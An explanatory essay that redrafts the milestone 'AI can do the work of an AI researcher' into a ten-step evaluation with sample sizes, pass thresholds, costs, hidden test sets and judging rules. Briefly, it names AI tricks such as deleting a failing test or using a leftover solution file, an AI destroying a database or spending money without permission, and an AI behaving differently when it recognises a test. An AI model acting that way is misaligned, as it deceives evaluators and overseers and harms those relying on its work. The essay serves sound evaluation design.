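The milestone "AI can do the work of an AI researcher" doesn't specify which work, which researcher, how reliably the AI must perform or who decides, so a company could claim it after one good demonstration and a sceptic could deny it indefinitely. Ten steps can turn it into a test that an evaluator could run. The resulting milestone is an illustration that no organisation has adopted, and another drafter could reasonably choose different numbers.

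Some of the steps follow published guidance. Bean and colleagues ended their review of benchmarks with eight recommendations and a checklist. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026), its advice for outside evaluators. It covers automatically marked tests and leaves AI agents and expert assessment to other documents, although many of its practices also apply to agents. A test of research needs both agents and expert judges, so the steps adapt this advice.

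1. State the purpose and the costlier error. The milestone will settle public forecasts and help research managers decide whether to hand work over to AI. A false pass costs more than a false fail here, because managers would build on unreliable research. Doubtful results therefore count against the AI.
2. Define the ability and its limits. The AI has to do research on language models that a person could do at a computer, in projects of up to a month. Managing staff and raising money don't count, and neither does repeating a published experiment.
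3. Name the comparator. People with three to five years' experience at an AI company attempt a random fifth of the tasks under the same rules. They may use AI tools that were on sale by a fixed date, since newer tools would keep raising the standard.
4. Freeze the model, then draw the tasks at random. Once the developer has handed over the model and its harness, nobody may change them. The judge draws tasks from everything that a group of laboratories starts work on over the next three months. The list includes work the laboratories meant to give to AI, because otherwise it would consist mainly of work that AI does badly.
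5. Fix the budget, tools, human help and number of attempts. The AI may run any number of copies, but they may cost no more than a comparator would earn for the same task. Both sides get the same deadline, software and computing power for experiments. Both may send written questions to whoever set the task, and nobody else may help. The AI gets one attempt per task, and each developer may enter once every six months.
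6. Set a threshold with a confidence level. The AI has to succeed on at least 45 of 50 tasks, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that it would succeed on more than 80% of such tasks.
7. Count rule-breaking as failure. The judge checks full records of the AI's work for tricks such as deleting a test that fails or using a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Another AI can scan the records, provided that people check a sample of its findings.
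8. Require every essential skill separately. The AI faces four sets of 50 tasks: choosing experiments, building and running them, interpreting results, and taking a whole project from question to conclusion. It has to reach 45 in every set, so excellent code can't make up for badly chosen experiments.
9. Name an independent judge. A panel with no financial stake in any AI developer runs the test. Three researchers assess each piece of work without knowing who did it, using criteria that the panel wrote beforehand, and at least two have to accept it as finished. The panel publishes its plan before it receives the model, and publishes every result afterwards.
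10. Write a rule for amendments. The panel may clarify the wording until it receives the model. Any later change gets a new version number and applies only to later tests. If the money runs out or the laboratories stop supplying tasks, the panel announces "not tested" rather than "not reached".

### Which tasks go on the list

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling, and at least 27% relied partly on whatever material was easy to get. Their example is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

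For research, the easy tasks would be those with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which are also the ones AI does best. The International Network warns that automating scoring pushes evaluators towards testing abilities that a machine can score. The four sets of tasks therefore need human judges, even though human judges cost more and disagree more often.

Separate sets are useful only if they measure separate skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes two checks. Tests of the same ability should rank AI systems similarly, and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable. If scores for choosing experiments correlated with coding scores as strongly as two coding tests correlate with each other, the experiment-choice set might measure little besides coding.

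### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose an AI would succeed on a fraction p of all tasks of some kind. If the tasks are independent, its chance of succeeding on n in a row is pⁿ. For 80% and 95% reliability,

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044 and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

An AI that was only 80% reliable would succeed 14 times in a row less than 5% of the time. So 14 straight successes support a claim of 80% reliability at 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, a claim of 95% reliability requires 59 straight successes, and a claim of 99% requires 299.

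A 95% confidence level means that an AI that falls short would pass the test at most 5% of the time. An AI that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

A test that requires a perfect streak can reject a good system over a single failure. A larger sample can allow some failures at the same confidence level.

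| Successes required | Chance of passing at 80% reliability | At 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 14 | 4.4% | 23% | 49% |
| 45 of 50 | 4.8% | 62% | 96% |
| 87 of 100 | 4.7% | 88% | Over 99% |

The test requires passing 45 of 50 tasks because an AI that is 95% reliable would nearly always meet that threshold, but would have only an even chance of passing the 14-task test.

Requiring a pass in all four sets excludes more good systems without making it easier for weak ones to pass. An AI that is 80% reliable at its worst skill passes that set less than 5% of the time, so its chance of passing the whole test is also below 5%. If results in the four sets are independent, an AI that is 95% reliable at everything passes the whole test 86% of the time, and one that is 90% reliable passes 14% of the time.

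The calculation also assumes that the 50 tasks are unrelated. If the set contained ten tasks from each of five projects, and results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, the 50 tasks would provide as much information as about 18 independent ones.

Repeating tasks doesn't solve this. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running ten tasks five times each gives a precise result for those ten, but is much weaker evidence of how the AI would do on others.

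Repeated runs show whether an AI is consistent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends several runs per task, and its researchers used five when they tested 14 models. Two AIs might each succeed 70% of the time, but one might always fail the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably. A manager can assign the tasks the first AI fails to people, but can't do this with the second because no one knows which tasks it will fail. Five attempts at each of a few extra tasks would show the difference, without counting towards the result.

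### Why long tasks are expensive

Fifty-nine one-minute questions take a person about an hour. Fifty-nine projects of 160 hours each take nearly five working years.

Suppose that tasks in the four sets take a person 20, 40, 20 and 160 hours on average. One human attempt at every task would take

50 × (20 + 40 + 20 + 160) = 12,000 hours,

or six working years. At $250 an hour, that is $3 million. Having people attempt only a fifth of the tasks cuts the cost to $600,000. If each of the three judges needs one hour for every ten hours of work, judging the AI's results adds another $900,000. The AI may also spend up to $3 million under its own budget, so one test could cost well over $4 million before anyone pays for the experiments.

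An evaluator can save money by giving the AI one task at a time and stopping at the sixth failure, since the AI can no longer reach 45 successes. An AI that succeeds half the time would fail its sixth task after about 12 tasks on average. But with month-long projects, this could take a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Running the projects in batches is faster but saves less money.

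The International Network advises evaluators to calculate how many tasks they need and weigh that against the cost. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A cheaper test for this milestone could use shorter projects, but passing it would support only a claim about shorter projects.

### Hidden tests and the trust they require

A hidden test set consists of tasks the developer hasn't seen. Bean and colleagues think benchmark questions are likely to end up in training data even when developers act in good faith. Models did significantly worse on new questions that resembled those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which suggests the models had seen some of the originals. Even without a leak, developers can fit their methods to a popular benchmark by keeping the changes that raise their scores on it.

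Evaluators can make the same mistake by adjusting a model's instructions and settings on the tasks used for the final score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential errors. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for exploration, with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. For the researcher milestone, developers could practise on tasks from earlier tests.

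In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, in an environment closed to outsiders. MeriTalk's *NIST launches AI technology evaluation program* reports that the programme will start with models that handle both images and text.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret makes them harder to leak but also harder to check. Scale AI, a company that builds AI benchmarks, released a set of 600 chemistry questions in October 2026 in partnership with a centre at NIST. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, argued in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that held-out data lets people "trust the results". But people still have to trust that the questions are sound, the marking is fair and no developer has a copy. Engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified and its successor found faults because they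 could read the tests.

Either the evaluator or the developer also has to give up control of something valuable. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, so the evaluator can't safely use them again. If the evaluator runs the model, the developer has to hand over the model's weights, which competitors and foreign governments might want to steal.

New tasks require less trust because they have to stay secret only until the test is over. When the panel draws the tasks, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that doesn't reveal the tasks but that anyone can later recompute from the full list. After the test, the panel publishes the tasks so that outsiders can confirm that nobody swapped them and look for faults. However, laboratories may not want to publish their current research, and the public would have to take the panel's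 word for any task they withheld.

### Ways to pass without the ability

The list of tasks is the easiest part of the redrafted milestone to game. A laboratory that wants a particular AI to pass can break its projects into small pieces with clear instructions before it lists them, and choosing tasks at random from that list does not remove the bias. To prevent this, the panel should exclude tasks from the developer being tested, choose the other laboratories itself and use records that those laboratories already keep for their own purposes.

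Plausible but wrong research is harder to screen out. Suppose an AI does sound work on 75% of tasks, and the judges miss half of the flawed results. They would accept 87.5% of its work, and its chance of passing at least 45 of 50 tasks would rise from under 1% to 39%. The panel could include work with known faults among the submissions to measure how many the judges catch. It could also treat a pass as provisional for a year while other researchers try to reproduce a sample of the results.

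An AI can also pass by luck if enough developers enter. If ten developers each enter an AI that is 80% reliable at its weakest skill and nearly perfect at the rest, there is about a 39% chance that at least one passes. Requiring a second pass on new tasks cuts that to about 2%, but doubles the cost. These false passes would be minor, since the AIs would be right at the required level.

A count of successes treats all failures equally. An AI that does good work on 49 tasks and deletes a shared database on the 50th would pass easily. The Princeton University researchers recommend reporting how severe failures are as well as how often they happen. The milestone could include a short list of failures that disqualify an AI outright, such as destroying data or spending money without permission.

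The AI might also behave differently because it recognises a test. The International Network asks evaluators to report any signs of this, but warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Tasks from real work help because they look less artificial than exam questions, but nobody can be sure that they help enough.

Even a genuine pass wouldn't justify the original sentence, because researchers also pursue ideas for years and the test covers a month at most. The test also leaves open whether a company could do without its research staff, which is the same question that makes the automated coder so hard to observe. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check for whether a headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria beneath it. By that standard, the milestone needs a more modest name, such as "AI reliably completes month-long AI research projects".

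### Good systems that would fail

The strict rules also cause some AIs that should pass to fail. An AI that succeeds on 85% of tasks in every set exceeds the 80% success rate the milestone is meant to establish, but it has only a 22% chance of passing any one set and about a 0.2% chance of passing all four. Such an AI could still be very useful to a company that can check its work cheaply or let it try again.

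Experienced researchers might fail the test too. If they produce acceptable work on 75% of the tasks, each would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 45 out of 50. To pass, an AI would then have to be much more reliable than the people whose work it is supposed to do.

Comparing the AI directly with people would be fairer, but it would require many more human attempts. If both succeed 75% of the time, the panel would need about 230 tasks per set for the AI and another 230 for people to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the AI is no more than ten percentage points worse. In the illustrated test, people attempt only about ten. That is too few to estimate the human success rate reliably, though it can show that a set is far too hard, in which case the panel should withdraw the set and start again.

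Counting every broken rule as failure causes other mistakes. An AI might do excellent research but fail the task because it downloaded a harmless software package that wasn't on the approved list. The panel could reduce such cases by stating which breaches count as failure, though developers could then argue over each exception.

A safety policy can use the same test, but it needs a different pass mark because a false fail is then the worse error. The company should apply its precautions unless the test shows that the AI is below 80%, which in a set of 50 tasks means 34 successes or fewer. An AI with 35 to 44 successes would therefore trigger the precautions, even though it hadn't proved reliable enough to take over the work.

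### Exact rules or expert judgement

Even professional question writers sometimes write questions that can't be settled. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report that about 8% of Metaculus questions were annulled, though they give no source for that figure. For questions written by an AI system that their employer, FutureSearch, built, they estimated 3.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 8.4%.

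Questions can also be annulled for reasons other than ambiguity. An expert annulled three of 100 questions from the AI system, one because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection and two because the permitted sources didn't publish the necessary figures. An alternative source might have prevented some of these annulments. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to plan for such failures, define their terms and work through borderline cases before the question opens.

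The guidelines also recommend Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event had happened. "AI can do the work of an AI researcher" fails, because even perfect knowledge of the future wouldn't settle what counts as doing the work. The redrafted milestone passes, since a clairvoyant could look up the panel's verdict. A milestone that passes is easy to settle but may still be a poor measure, because any question with a named judge would pass, however arbitrary the judge's decisions.

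A named judge also makes the researcher test practical to use in forecasting questions. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, and the test takes thousands of hours. A forecasting question could instead ask whether the panel has announced a pass by a certain date.

A more detailed definition doesn't always reduce disputes. If each of ten rules has a 2% chance of being ambiguous, there is an 18% chance that at least one is. Ordinary words can be ambiguous too. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on the sale of cultured meat. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as a "restaurant" or as selling something "regularly", and an arbiter had to decide.

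Clear rules can still give the wrong answer. A contributor to the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says it is hard to write criteria that match the headline question, and gives the example of a market on the betting exchange Kalshi where many traders lost money. The contributor also notes that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against the fairly clear answer because of what most people consider a technicality.

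*Systematizing epistemics* describes a choice between writing the details in advance and stating general principles with a procedure for settling the details later. Exact rules let developers and forecasters know what will count, but that knowledge also makes the rules easier to game. Expert judgement is harder to game because experts can reject a trick that nobody foresaw. However, it is also harder to predict, and a panel can be biased or change its mind.

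The researcher milestone needs both exact rules and expert judgement. Exact rules suit things that can be counted, such as the number of attempts, the budget and the pass mark, because discretion there would mostly help people who want to manipulate the result. Experts are better placed to judge whether an experiment was worth running, because any checklist precise enough to replace their judgement would also give developers a target to train for.

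The panel could also be allowed to reject a pass that met the rules through a loophole. A false pass is the worse error here, so the panel should be able to overturn a pass but not a fail. It would have to publish its reasons and close the loophole in the next version of the definition. Under a safety policy, the panel would need the opposite power, to apply precautions to an AI that had stayed below the threshold on a technicality.

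Such a veto makes the result less predictable, but the drafters can measure by how much. Before the first test, they could give two separate panels the same 20 invented borderline cases. If the panels disagreed on only one or two, forecasters would have a fair idea of what to expect. If they disagreed on eight, the definition would need more work before anyone used it in a bet or a contract.
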